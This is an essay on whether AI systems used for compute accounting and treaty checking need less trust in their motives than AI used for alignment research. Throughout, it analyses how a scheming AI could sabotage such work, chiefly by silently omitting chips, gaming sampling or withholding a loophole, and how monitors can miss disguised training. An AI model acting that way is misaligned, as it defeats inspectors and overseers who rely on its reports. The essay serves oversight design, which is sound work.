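# Does Using AI to Restrain AI Development Require Less Trust in Its Motives Than Using AI for Alignment Research?

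## The claim, and what it means to trust an AI system's motives

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building and testing other AI systems. Researchers who fear that AI development could escape human control want to use some of this labour to reduce the danger, mainly in two ways. One is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to find out whether they do. The other is restraint work, which helps people slow, limit or stop AI development through tasks such as tracking the specialised chips that AI runs on, checking that companies keep to agreed limits, analysing treaties and planning enforcement.

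Whether AI is used to restrain AI development or to do alignment research, developers cannot reliably tell what a capable system is trying to achieve. A system with aims of its own might commit sabotage, deliberately producing worse or misleading work while appearing to help. One answer is that people can give the work of restraining AI development to systems whose motives they doubt, because its results are narrow and can be checked, while alignment research shapes later systems and is hard to check. If that is right, governments and companies could use AI to slow AI development before anyone has solved alignment, and use the time gained to solve it.

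### Two tasks and four premises

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) offers a concrete example of restraint work. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. To check that no large project was hidden elsewhere, the main chip makers would hand over their production and sales records, and the inspectors would compare these with the hardware at declared sites. Suppose the inspectors gave this comparison to an AI system, and the makers had sold 400,000 chips while the sites declared 385,000 (the figures are invented). The system would list the 15,000 chips unaccounted for, and an inspector could check any entry by calling the buyer and visiting the building. This job is a small part of compute accounting, the attempt to show that permitted work accounts for all large-scale use of AI chips.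 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to establish where chips are: physical inspection and on-chip mechanisms that attest their location remotely.

In alignment research, an AI system might study a new and more capable model before the developer puts that model to use. The system devises experiments, runs them, interprets the results and writes an assessment of how likely the new model is to deceive people. The developer can't check this assessment by visiting a building, but relies partly on it when deciding whether to let the new model help build the next one.

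The claim that the chip comparison needs less trust than the assessment rests on four premises:

1. The outputs of restraint work are narrow, such as a list of unmatched chips or a flagged clause in a treaty.
2. People can check these outputs, in the sense that someone can establish whether they are correct without relying on the system that produced them.
3. An error in them does limited damage.
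4. Alignment research differs on all three counts. Its outputs are open-ended and hard to check, and an error can pass into every later system that builds on them.

If all four hold, a system may be usable for restraint even when doubts about its motives rule it out for alignment research.

The premises need not all be true at once, though. A one-word answer to "Is the next model safe?" is as narrow as an output can be, but nobody can check it just by looking at it, whereas a mathematical proof may run to thousands of pages and still be easy for a machine to check. Narrow outputs do give a hostile system less room to do anything besides answer, such as hide instructions in computer code or manipulate its readers. The damage an output can do depends on who acts on it. A wrong entry in the list of 15,000 chips wastes an inspector's afternoon, but a list that leaves out a secret data centre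 could make a whole treaty ineffective.

A comment on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* partly supports the fourth premise. The commenter argues that research into making AI more capable can eventually be checked against objective measures such as revenue, whereas people can evaluate alignment only through "potentially faulty human judgement" and may not recover from getting it wrong. The claim also needs restraint work to have an objective measure, and the comment doesn't address this because it compares alignment research only with capability research.

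The claim gets much of its appeal from arms control. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that the nuclear powers could keep a treaty "in the absence of trust" because each could verify what the other did. But the distrusted party in those treaties was the state under inspection. When AI is used to restrain AI development, the distrusted AI helps carry out the inspection, so arrangements that work even when a state cheats may not be enough.

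### Carlsmith's three security factors

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) sets out a framework that includes both kinds of work. It divides a civilisation's ability to cope with dangerous AI into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given piece of development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. In Carlsmith's simplified model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation locates the frontier and the limit of the range, and capability restraint keeps the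 frontier from passing that limit.

He compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime ahead is gone.

Alignment research, as defined above, covers most of the first factor and a good deal of the second, and restraint work serves the third, but the two kinds of work overlap. In a follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith observes that AI-assisted risk evaluation can promote restraint, because a developer who understands the danger better may choose to stop. A company that halts training because of an AI-written risk assessment is practising restraint, but it relies on the kind of output that, according to the fourth premise, is hard to check.

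In the same essay, Carlsmith's examples of restraint range from AI negotiators, mechanisms that make commitments credible, on-chip monitoring and better export controls to cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and military enforcement, which he regards as one of the scariest applications. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also lists automated negotiation as a promising tool for coordination. The first three premises fit the chip list well but fit a negotiator or a cyberweapon badly, so an argument for restraint work in general that uses the chip list as its example relies on the least worrying case.

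Carlsmith also makes a point about capability that is easy to mistake for the claim itself. He describes a "sweet spot" at which AI systems are capable enough to radically strengthen the security factors but still cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He notes that the factors may have different sweet spots. For example, perhaps AI can help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires.

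That remark compares how capable a system must be for each job, but doesn't address how far people must rely on its motives. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that less capable systems are less likely to scheme, meaning to pursue a hidden objective covertly and strategically, and that people can oversee and control them more easily. So if weaker models suffice for restraint work, the people doing it can pick models that give them less to worry about. This benefit comes from using a weaker model, so it disappears if the same strong model does both jobs.

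When Carlsmith discusses trust, he does not exempt restraint work. He names three core objections to using AI for safety: people may be unable to evaluate the work, power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety work in particular, and systems capable enough to help may also be capable of taking over. He writes that all three can arise for any application, though their form varies. In a 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, adds that AI labour used for restraint must itself be "suitably safe". He also expects restraint to be harder to automate than technical research, because so much of it depends on decisions by people and institutions.

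The "spicy zone", as he calls it, lies beyond the sweet spot. Entering it means accepting what he calls "vulnerability to motivations", in which AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them to choose not to. This limits how far the claim extends, because a narrow task confines a system only if the system cannot break out of it. A model able to seize its own data centre is dangerous whether its assigned job is counting chips or studying its successor.

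### An ancestor of the claim, and its author's later doubts

The idea of choosing the least dangerous job is older. In *Minimality principle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) assumes that every increase in the power of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, adds danger. He argues that its builders should therefore have it carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AGI, and warns against judging it by how risky the physical actions look. He considers a search for strategies within a single field safer than a search across all fields. If the wider search is sometimes necessary, he says, the builders should make it rare and visible, require permission for each instance and have people validate the results.

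The proposal in Yudkowsky's entry resembles the modern claim in that the system's purpose is to hold back other AI projects, and it should do no more dangerous thinking than that purpose requires. Matching chips against sales records would require little such thinking, since it stays in one field. Research on a successor's hidden goals requires a system to think about how AI deceives its overseers, which is a poor subject to give a system whose own motives are in doubt. But Yudkowsky does not draw this contrast. The entry does not present alignment research as the rival use, and it includes validation by people as a safeguard without suggesting that this makes the machine's motives unimportant.

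In a later essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no task modest enough to be safe would prevent everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He calls a task that would do so a "pivotal act". He also argues that checking the AI's plan would not help. People need an AI for a pivotal act only if it can work out something they cannot, and in that case they cannot use their own knowledge to trace what its plan will do.

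Yudkowsky's dilemma is a strong argument against a single AI-made plan for rescuing the world, but a weaker one against clerical work inside a treaty that governments have already signed. In that work, governments hold the power to stop a project, and the AI speeds up a job that people know how to do. AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could verify a slowdown with existing methods. Carlsmith, too, expects safety to come from many separate improvements, none of them decisive. The dilemma still applies in part, because an AI adds less the more completely people could do the job themselves. Carlsmith also grants that if the obstacle to a global pause is political will, it is unclear how much AI labour alone would help. The claim is most useful for jobs that are tedious to do and quick to check.

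Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closest to stating the claim explicitly in a comment on *The Checklist*, an outline by Anthropic's Sam Bowman of what success at AI safety would involve. Greenblatt hopes that AI systems will eventually be trustworthy enough for people to defer to them on high-stakes questions even when nobody checks the answers. Before then, he writes, people could use what he calls AI control, safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even from a system that is trying to cause it, and put huge amounts of AI labour into buying time. His examples of such work include better satellite tracking of data centres and better ways to verify agreements.

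This does order the work by trust, with some restraint work possible before full deference. But Greenblatt does not say that alignment research has to wait for deference, and control methods could cover some of that research too. Redwood Research also lists buying time among the key tasks for the systems to which people eventually defer, along with aligning the next generation and making good strategic decisions. Buying time therefore includes tasks that could come before deference, such as improving a satellite tracker, and tasks that would come after it, such as deciding how to handle a rival state. None of these writers defends all four premises together; the claim combines things they have said separately.

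### Motives and competence

Trusting an AI system's motives means relying on it not to want to deceive or sabotage, while trusting its competence means relying on it to be able to do the work. A bookkeeper, for example, can fail an employer by miscounting or by embezzling. Tests with known answers will reveal a bookkeeper who counts badly, but they are a weak guide to whether one is embezzling, because an embezzler has every reason to count correctly while the boss is watching. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI system with strategic awareness can likewise choose its visible behaviour in order to deceive, so people cannot determine what it wants from the behaviour they observe.

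Redwood Research separates motives from competence when it sets out what safe deference would require. The systems must not be scheming, and they must also be effective on work that is messy, conceptually confusing and hard to check, which takes good judgement in areas with little feedback. An honest system could be incapable of such work. An intermediate case is a system that has no hidden plan but has learned to produce work its graders like, whether or not the work is sound. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation failures from sabotage partly because people can misjudge an AI's work even when nobody has tried to fool them.

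Arguments for using AI in restraint work often confuse trust in a system's competence with trust in its motives. If a model reads ledgers well and does alignment research badly, it is more competent at ledgers, but we can't infer anything about its motives from that. A good check reduces the need for both kinds of trust, because an inspector who finds the chips at the locations the system listed doesn't need to care whether the system was competent or well-meaning.

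People can also trust a piece of work without trusting its maker. Tom Davidson suggests that staff at AI companies might put a lot of trust in AI systems' work without believing the systems are aligned, for instance by dividing the work into many narrow tasks for non-agentic AIs (roughly, tools that answer a request without pursuing goals of their own) or by setting up a system of checks. He is writing about automating AI research, so these methods are also available for alignment research, which includes many small tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to run or an experiment that someone else can repeat. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for the overall conclusions of alignment research and weak for many of the smaller tasks behind them. Redwood Research allows for this difference by treating trust task by task, so that people might defer to AI on some tasks and keep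 strict control of others or do them themselves.

### A proof that a computer checks

A computer-checked proof requires almost no trust in the motives of whoever produced it. A person first writes the statement to be proved in a formal language. The prover, human or AI, then supplies a proof in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A proof that passes is valid even if the prover wanted to mislead its readers. People still have to trust the statement, the starting assumptions, and the checking program, which can be short enough for experts to study line by line.

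A valid proof can fail to guarantee what people want if the statement it proves is incomplete. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks an AI to prove that its output is always in ascending order. A program that discards the list and returns nothing satisfies that condition. The proof is valid, but the person forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Carlsmith raises the possibility of using AI labour to prove large amounts of software secure, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to break into computers. Someone would have to define "secure" as a precise list of properties, and if an attacker got in by a way the list omits, every proof would still be valid. If people let the distrusted system write the list too, they are relying on its motives again.

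A second gap is that the checker cannot detect a true proof that the system found and withheld, though it can reject a false one. The chip comparison has the same weakness, and it is more serious there. Inspectors can confirm or dismiss each chip on the list, but they have nothing to inspect if the system left a chip off.

### How much doubt a task can bear

Most work offers nothing as good as a proof, and the useful question is how much doubt about motives a given task can stand. A simple model makes the question precise. Let *q* be the chance that the system attempts sabotage on the task, *d* the chance that a check catches an attempt, *L* the loss if the attempt passes, and *R* the expected loss that people are willing to accept. Sabotage happens and gets through with probability *q*(1 − *d*), so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. People can accept the arrangement if this is no greater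 than *R*, which means that

*q* ≤ *R* / ((1 − *d*)*L*).

The right-hand side is the task's tolerance, the highest chance of sabotage that people can accept. The model leaves out honest mistakes and treats sabotage as harmless once someone catches it.

If *R* is 1 and a ledger check has a *d* of 0.95 and an *L* of 100, one attempt in twenty gets past the check and the average loss per attempt is 5. People can then tolerate a *q* of 0.2, which means they could use a system that they thought had a one in five chance of trying to cheat them. The table compares this with two other cases. All the numbers are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

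| Task | *d* | *L* | Average loss per attempt, (1 − *d*)*L* | Highest tolerable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, good check | 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Safety assessment | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.002 |
| Ledger, poor check and high stakes | 0.2 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.00125 |

The first two rows show the claim as its supporters picture it. The ledger can be used with a hundred times as much doubt about the system's motives as the assessment, because the better check and the smaller loss each contribute a factor of ten. In the last row the task is still a ledger, but the check misses four in five attempts at deception, and a successful deception does as much damage as a false safety assessment, perhaps because it hides an entire forbidden project. Using this ledger requires more trust in the system's motives than using the assessment does. The comparison depends on *d*, *L* and *q*, none of which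 can be determined from the name of the task.

The formula also shows when people need no trust in a system's motives, rather than just less. If (1 − *d*)*L* is at most *R*, they can accept the work even from a system that is certain to attempt sabotage. With *R* at 1, the check must catch at least 99 attempts in 100 if the loss is 100, and 999 in 1,000 if the loss is 1,000. Improving a check raises the tolerance most when the check is already good. Raising *d* from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the first ledger's tolerance from 0.2 to 1, while raising the safety assessment's *d* by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.54, raises its tolerance only from 0.002 to about 0.0022.

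A high tolerance helps only if the real *q* is below it, and *q* may differ between jobs because the same system may have more reason to sabotage one than the other. A ledger that tolerates a *q* of 0.2 is no use if the system's chance of cheating on ledgers is 0.5, while an assessment that tolerates only 0.002 is acceptable if the system's chance of cheating on it is 0.001.

An inspectorate can also easily overestimate *d*. It might plant random mistakes in a set of ledgers, find that its reviewers catch 95 per cent of them, and enter 0.95 in the formula. But that figure describes honest mistakes, which can occur anywhere. A saboteur that knows how the reviewers work will put its one false entry or omission where they do not look, and the same review might then catch very little. Independent evidence is the best remedy. AI Frontiers would have inspectors study satellite images and electricity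 use as well as the chip makers' records, so they might notice a data centre that the ledger left out.

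## What can be checked in compute accounting and treaty analysis

In compute accounting, the owners of large numbers of AI chips first declare which chips they have and what those chips did. A verifier, perhaps a rival government or an international agency, then tries to establish that the declarations are true and complete. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier has to show both that the declared work took place as described and broke no rule, and that no other large job ran on either known or hidden chips. They point out that a cheater will target the weakest part of such a scheme, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection at that part.

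The verifier locates the chips, has their jobs registered, reruns a sample of those jobs, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). An AI system could help with every step, but how much people must rely on it varies by step.

### Locating the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies can make advanced chips that inspectors can monitor the supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, compare serial numbers with the makers' records and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. Governments could start on this almost immediately, according to the *Summary* of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),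 whose governance team wrote both. Chips that report their own location would spare inspectors a site visit, but anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make it report a false location.

An AI system could match chip serial numbers against production and sales records, but if the records are clean, a short program can do the same job by printing every number that appears in one list and not the other. Each government can run its own copy and would immediately see if an AI system had left 50 missing chips off its list.

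AI becomes useful when the records are messy, for example because a reseller went bankrupt or someone mistyped a serial number. The system then has to judge whether two entries describe the same chip, and a false match can hide a missing chip. Inspectors who follow up only on unmatched entries won't catch this, so they also need to pick some matched entries at random and read the serial numbers on the chips in the rack.

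Older chips are harder to track. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out much of this scheme, warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to find. Any chips they can't find limit how small a forbidden training run the system can detect.

### Registering their jobs

Next, each operator records what its chips did: which program ran, on what data, on which chips and for how long. For cloud companies, which rent their chips to others, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for each customer's total:

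computing done = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Under this proposal, providers would report the totals twice a year to the US Commerce Department's export control bureau or to accredited auditors. They would probably also have to share data with one another, since a customer could otherwise stay under a limit by splitting its use among several providers.

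An AI system could add up the entries in an organisation's compute records and look for errors, such as two jobs recorded on the same chip at the same hour. It could also flag entries that are implausible for that organisation. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. An auditor can redo the arithmetic, look up the overlapping entries and ask the company to explain the simulations.

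None of this shows that the entries in the register are true. The operator reports them itself, and if they are false, the total will be false even when the addition is correct.

### Re-running a sample

The verifier can test the entries by repeating some of the work, a method called partial re-running. The operator hands over the code, data and intermediate results of a declared job, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of it to check whether the results match. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work. The trusted centre would ideally report only whether the declaration is accurate, because the code and the models are among the operator's most valuable secrets.

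*SciCheck* (2026) explains that two training runs that follow the same procedure but start from different random numbers produce different, equally valid models. A verifier who retrained the model from scratch would therefore learn little from a mismatch. Shavit and Baker and colleagues adopt a method from earlier research that uses checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that the operator saves during training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, applies the declared data and settings, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, the verifier can rerun a random sample of requests.

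How many re-runs does this take? Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips running for 720 hours, about a month, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and that a forbidden training run needs 1 million. The operator disguises the run as permitted jobs. The verifier picks a chip-hour at random and re-runs the piece of work that supposedly filled it. Each pick has a chance *f* = 1/7.2, or about 0.139, of landing on the forbidden run, and the chance that at least one of *n* picks does so is

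1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 20 re-runs, this comes to about 95 per cent. The verifier has to sample by chip-hour, not by register entry, because if the operator entered the forbidden run as one job among 5,000, a draw of 20 entries would have only a 1 in 250 chance of including it.

The table shows what happens when the operator hides the run differently. All the figures assume the same site and the same forbidden run.

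| How the operator hides the run | *f* | Re-runs for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Among one month's declared jobs | 0.139 | about 20 |
| The same, but a re-run exposes the disguise only half the time | 0.069 | about 42 |
| Among declared jobs, spread over a year | 0.0114 | about 260 |
| On chips missing from the register | 0 | no number is enough |

If the operator spreads the run over a year, the verifier needs 260 re-runs, which is only about 22 a month. The operator mainly gains time. After the first month's 20 re-runs, the verifier has only about a 21 per cent chance of having caught the slow run, and by then the operator may have learned something from the unfinished model.

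The idea of sampling comes from Shavit, who applied it to chips rather than jobs. Each AI chip would save a record of the model in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would examine a random selection of chips. They would need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit estimated that it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, from a stock of 10 million chips, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

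The arithmetic fails if anyone who wants to hide the run can choose or predict the sample. An AI system that both compiled the register and selected the 20 jobs could pick 20 accurately recorded jobs, and every re-run would succeed. Similarly, Shavit's chips save their records at random moments because an operator who knew the moment in advance could swap in a harmless model just before it. A simple remedy is for the operator to fix the register first, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and for the two sides then to draw the sample by public lottery. An AI system can still carry out the re-runs and compare the results, because people can repeat any comparison they doubt.

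A second weakness is that a re-run can succeed even when the declaration is false. Baker and colleagues describe training code that copies in values the operator computed beforehand, and registers that join pieces of different jobs at so few points that a random sample is unlikely to include one. An operator could also inflate its figures by declaring that a job ran more often than it did, or by submitting code full of calculations that the chips never performed. In either case, the job is real and the verifier gets the declared result, but it used less computing than the register shows, which leaves chip-hours free for something else.

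To counter spoofing, inspectors can run tests that need little compute on every segment, not just the sample. They can also search for near-duplicates to find jobs that the operator declared twice, and have programmers or an AI system read the code. Baker and colleagues think unused calculations will be the hardest trick to counter, and note that researchers have tested the defences only in limited experiments. If a spoof gets past every re-run, the chance of detection is zero however large the sample, just as it is for chips outside the register.

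### Counting what remains

The last step is to subtract the chip-hours the site can account for from its total. In the example, the site must account for more than 6.2 million of its 7.2 million monthly chip-hours, or 86 per cent, to leave too few for a forbidden run. Over a year the total grows to 87.6 million, but a forbidden run still takes only 1 million, so the site must account for almost 99 per cent. An uncertainty of 5 per cent covers 360,000 chip-hours over one month, too few for a forbidden run, but 4.4 million over a year, enough for four.

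Such uncertainty is realistic, because nobody can directly read off how much work a chip has done. Chips reach anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job, according to Baker and colleagues. A verifier who knows how many operations a declared job required must assume a utilisation to convert them into chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator secretly achieves 50, work that the verifier expects to fill all 7.2 million chip-hours takes only 5.76 million, leaving the operator 1.44 million to spare.

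Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier assume that operators are highly efficient. But an honest operator with slow software would then be unable to account for all its computing time and would look guilty. They suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

An AI system could estimate the best achievable speed for each type of job. Shifting that estimate by ten percentage points would greatly help someone who is cheating, and would look like an ordinary technical judgement. Engineers can check the estimate by running the job on similar chips and timing it. This takes more skill than checking a serial number but doesn't require trusting the system.

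Power meters offer separate evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Tom Kimpson and two colleagues, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could be taking place at a given power reading. Kimpson's later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), reports that this limit is much lower when the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

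### Violations that no report mentions

If the system leaves a chip off the list, inspectors have nothing to examine, and the same problem recurs at every step. People can confirm a reported violation by visiting the building, redoing the calculation or repeating the job. But a report of no violation reads the same whether the site is clean or the system missed or hid a violation. In the formula for how much doubt a task can tolerate, the chance of catching sabotage by omission therefore depends entirely on evidence from outside the report.

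Kimpson's experiment shows how misleading the absence of an alarm can be, even when the monitoring instrument has no motives. It recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work and during training, some of it hidden inside permitted work. A monitoring program learned the pattern of permitted work from one set of recordings and set its alarm threshold using another. When the first set covered every kind of permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

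Kimpson then trained the program only on recordings of the chip generating text, but kept recordings of the idle chip in the set used to choose the threshold. The program now rated idling as unusual, so the threshold rose high enough to let idling through, and hidden training could pass too. In the test, the program missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is not evidence that a monitor works.

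One remedy is to test the monitor on a case whose answer is known. The working version flagged all the recordings of undisguised training, while the broken one flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But the test has to resemble the violation it is meant to detect. In another trial, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the threshold, as a cheating operator might. The monitor then completely missed one well-disguised training run but still flagged over 99 per cent of the undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have passed it.

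The experiment used one chip and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the approach to whole data centres and finds that a power meter can reveal training hidden in workloads declared as inference, although it relies on simulated power readings.

The most useful outside evidence comes from people who had no part in writing the register. If chip makers' records show that 10,400 chips went to a site whose register lists 10,000, the verifier knows that 400 are unaccounted for, even before finding them. Those 400 chips would need 2,500 hours, or about 104 days, to complete the forbidden run in the example, so the verifier also knows roughly how urgent the matter is. A physical count can then show whether the chips are in the building.

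Employees are another source of information. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI publicly credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, any of whom might report a large violation. They suggest showing staff parts of their employer's declaration, so that someone who knows what the chips actually ran can spot a mismatch. Staff would also routinely visit a building that the verifier secures, so the employer would find it hard to tell who had reported something. This method gets weaker as companies automate their research, because fewer people know what the chips are doing.

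A recording device could also help check which jobs a known data centre has run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that stores a fingerprint and a time stamp for all data entering or leaving the site. The operator must later produce declared jobs that match this traffic. The design does not address undeclared chips elsewhere.

Hidden chips have become a more serious worry as developers learn to train models across many locations. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a well-funded developer that divides a training run among sites too small to require registration. The simulations suggest that such a developer could exceed the computing limits in existing laws and proposals, although they extrapolate far beyond any published run of this kind. Rahman mostly favours old-fashioned countermeasures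 such as chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Splitting a project across sites requires more chips and staff, so there is more for each of these methods to detect.

A second automated check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose one system reviews purchase records, another reviews satellite images, and each misses one hidden site in five. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one site in 25. If both are copies of the same AI model and share a blind spot or a motive to conceal sites, the second may add nothing.

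### A limit on bandwidth

Physical restrictions can reduce how much the verifier has to detect. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods, which are small groups with fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else. Pods that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a pod that answers written questions only has to send and receive text. A slow enough connection would therefore prevent joint training but allow text services to keep running.

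Their sample calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained largely in pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips:

- **Ordinary training.** After each batch of data, every pod has an adjustment to share for each of the model's 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that makes about 810 gigabytes (GB). A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 GB per second.
- **Text inference.** Published tests show 16 chips reading about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which scales up to 40,000 for a pod of 128. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, about 1.5 million times less than training.
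- **Training adapted to slow connections.** Scher and Thiergart assume that pods can exchange data 100 times less often and compress it by a factor of 100. They then have to move about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second.

The proposed limit is 1 megabit (125 KB) per second, slightly more than text inference needs and about a hundredth of what the adapted training needs. If the forbidden run of 1 million chip-hours were confined to a single pod, its 128 chips would take about 7,800 hours, or nearly eleven months, to complete it.

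Inspectors need very little trust in any AI system to enforce such a limit. They can examine the cables and switches, time a data transfer and watch the equipment by camera without seeing the operator's code. But they have to make sure the pod has no secret second connection.

Scher and Thiergart present the numbers as an illustration and list many reasons for caution. Several of the inputs are rough guesses, and there is little public data on how fast large pods process text. At 1 megabit per second, loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional faster transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. The connection might be too slow for images and video. The limit would also be much less effective if training came to consist mainly of models generating text for other models to learn from, because the limit permits text generation.

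Their biggest uncertainty is progress in distributed training, and results from 2026 have reduced the safety margin. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, with each participant receiving at most 500 megabits per second and sending at most 110. According to Rahman, the project compressed the data participants exchanged by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, more than the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart assumed. Using 146 in their calculation lowers the bandwidth needed for training from 13.1 to about 9 MB per second, still some 70 times the proposed limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations in which a newer method needs orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training, so whoever sets the limit will have to keep revising it.

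Rahman rejects bandwidth caps as a way to stop hidden sites, because nobody can police every fast internet connection in a country. That objection doesn't apply to pods that inspectors can visit. In Rahman's simulations, cutting the bandwidth between sites from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the hardware cost of a run of 10^25 operations about ninetyfold, which suggests that slow connections are a serious obstacle. The simulated sites are smaller than the pods Scher and Thiergart have in mind, so the figure is only a rough guide.

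### Proving the checking software correct

An AI system could also write the software that does the checking and then take no further part. People would have to trust the program, but not the system's behaviour during an inspection. They can read the code if the program is simple, or ask for a formal proof that it does what it should if it is complicated. A computer can check such a proof regardless of who wrote it.

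Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed formal verification as one way to examine an operator's code, but warned that it might severely constrain how programmers write that code. AI systems that write the proofs as well as the code could reduce the work required.

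The exact statement being proved still matters, as it did for the sorting program that returned nothing. An AI system could prove that a program for matching serial numbers never crashes, but the program could still produce the wrong list.

The important property of that program is easy to state. Its output must contain exactly those serial numbers that appear in the makers' records but in no site's declaration. An engineer can compare that sentence with its formal version and, once the program is proved to meet it, no longer needs to trust whoever wrote the code. The proof would still cover only the program, not the records it is given. If a chip maker deletes 400 chips from its records, the program will run correctly but won't list them. The verifier also needs to know that the computer is running the proved program and not an altered copy.

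Other parts of compute accounting are harder to state precisely. For example, nobody knows how to fully specify what it means for training code to contain no tricks that a re-run would fail to detect, because new tricks keep turning up.

### Checking treaty text

Treaty analysis also mixes claims that people can confirm with omissions that they cannot see. Suppose a foreign ministry asks an AI system to find problems in a 200-page draft. If the system quotes Article 7, a text search shows within seconds whether the article contains those words. If it claims that Article 7 permits something that Article 19 forbids, a lawyer can compare the two. Lawyers may disagree about whether the articles conflict, but they can argue from the text without considering the system's motives. They should read both articles in full, since an accurate quotation can leave out the exception in the next sentence.

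Even a report that the system found nothing can sometimes be tested. A simple program can list every definition in the draft and every use of a term such as "covered chip", so the ministry can check for itself that every such term is defined. This works because the program can search the whole text for a pattern specified in advance.

Loopholes don't have a fixed pattern. Rahman found one in an agreement that Scher and other colleagues proposed in 2025. The draft required owners to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, explicitly to prevent developers from spreading a training run over many small clusters. But the rule measured only computing power, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster of them could stay under the threshold while holding more than three times the memory of the 16 H100s, and the extra memory makes distributed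 training easier. Rahman proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB.

Once Rahman pointed this out, anyone could confirm it from the definition and the chips' published specifications. Before that, a review that praised the draft's careful threshold would have looked thorough, and an AI system that noticed the gap and kept quiet would have produced the same review as one that missed it.

The ministry can estimate how many loopholes a reviewer misses by planting some in a copy of the draft and counting how many the reviewer finds. Kimpson's result suggests that a reviewer that catches every crude loophole may still miss a subtle one, and that a system that recognises the planted clauses may report them all but withhold the real one. The test is most informative when the planted loopholes resemble ones that a real cheat would want, such as the memory gap in the 2025 draft.

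Each government in a negotiation will have its own lawyers, and perhaps its own AI system, study the text, so at least readers with different interests will check it. But if one government's reviewers miss a clause that would harm it, the other readers help only if they have a reason to mention it. A government that finds a loophole it would like to use has every reason to say nothing. Outside researchers like Rahman are better placed to expose the loophole because they gain by publishing what they find, provided they see the draft before the governments sign.

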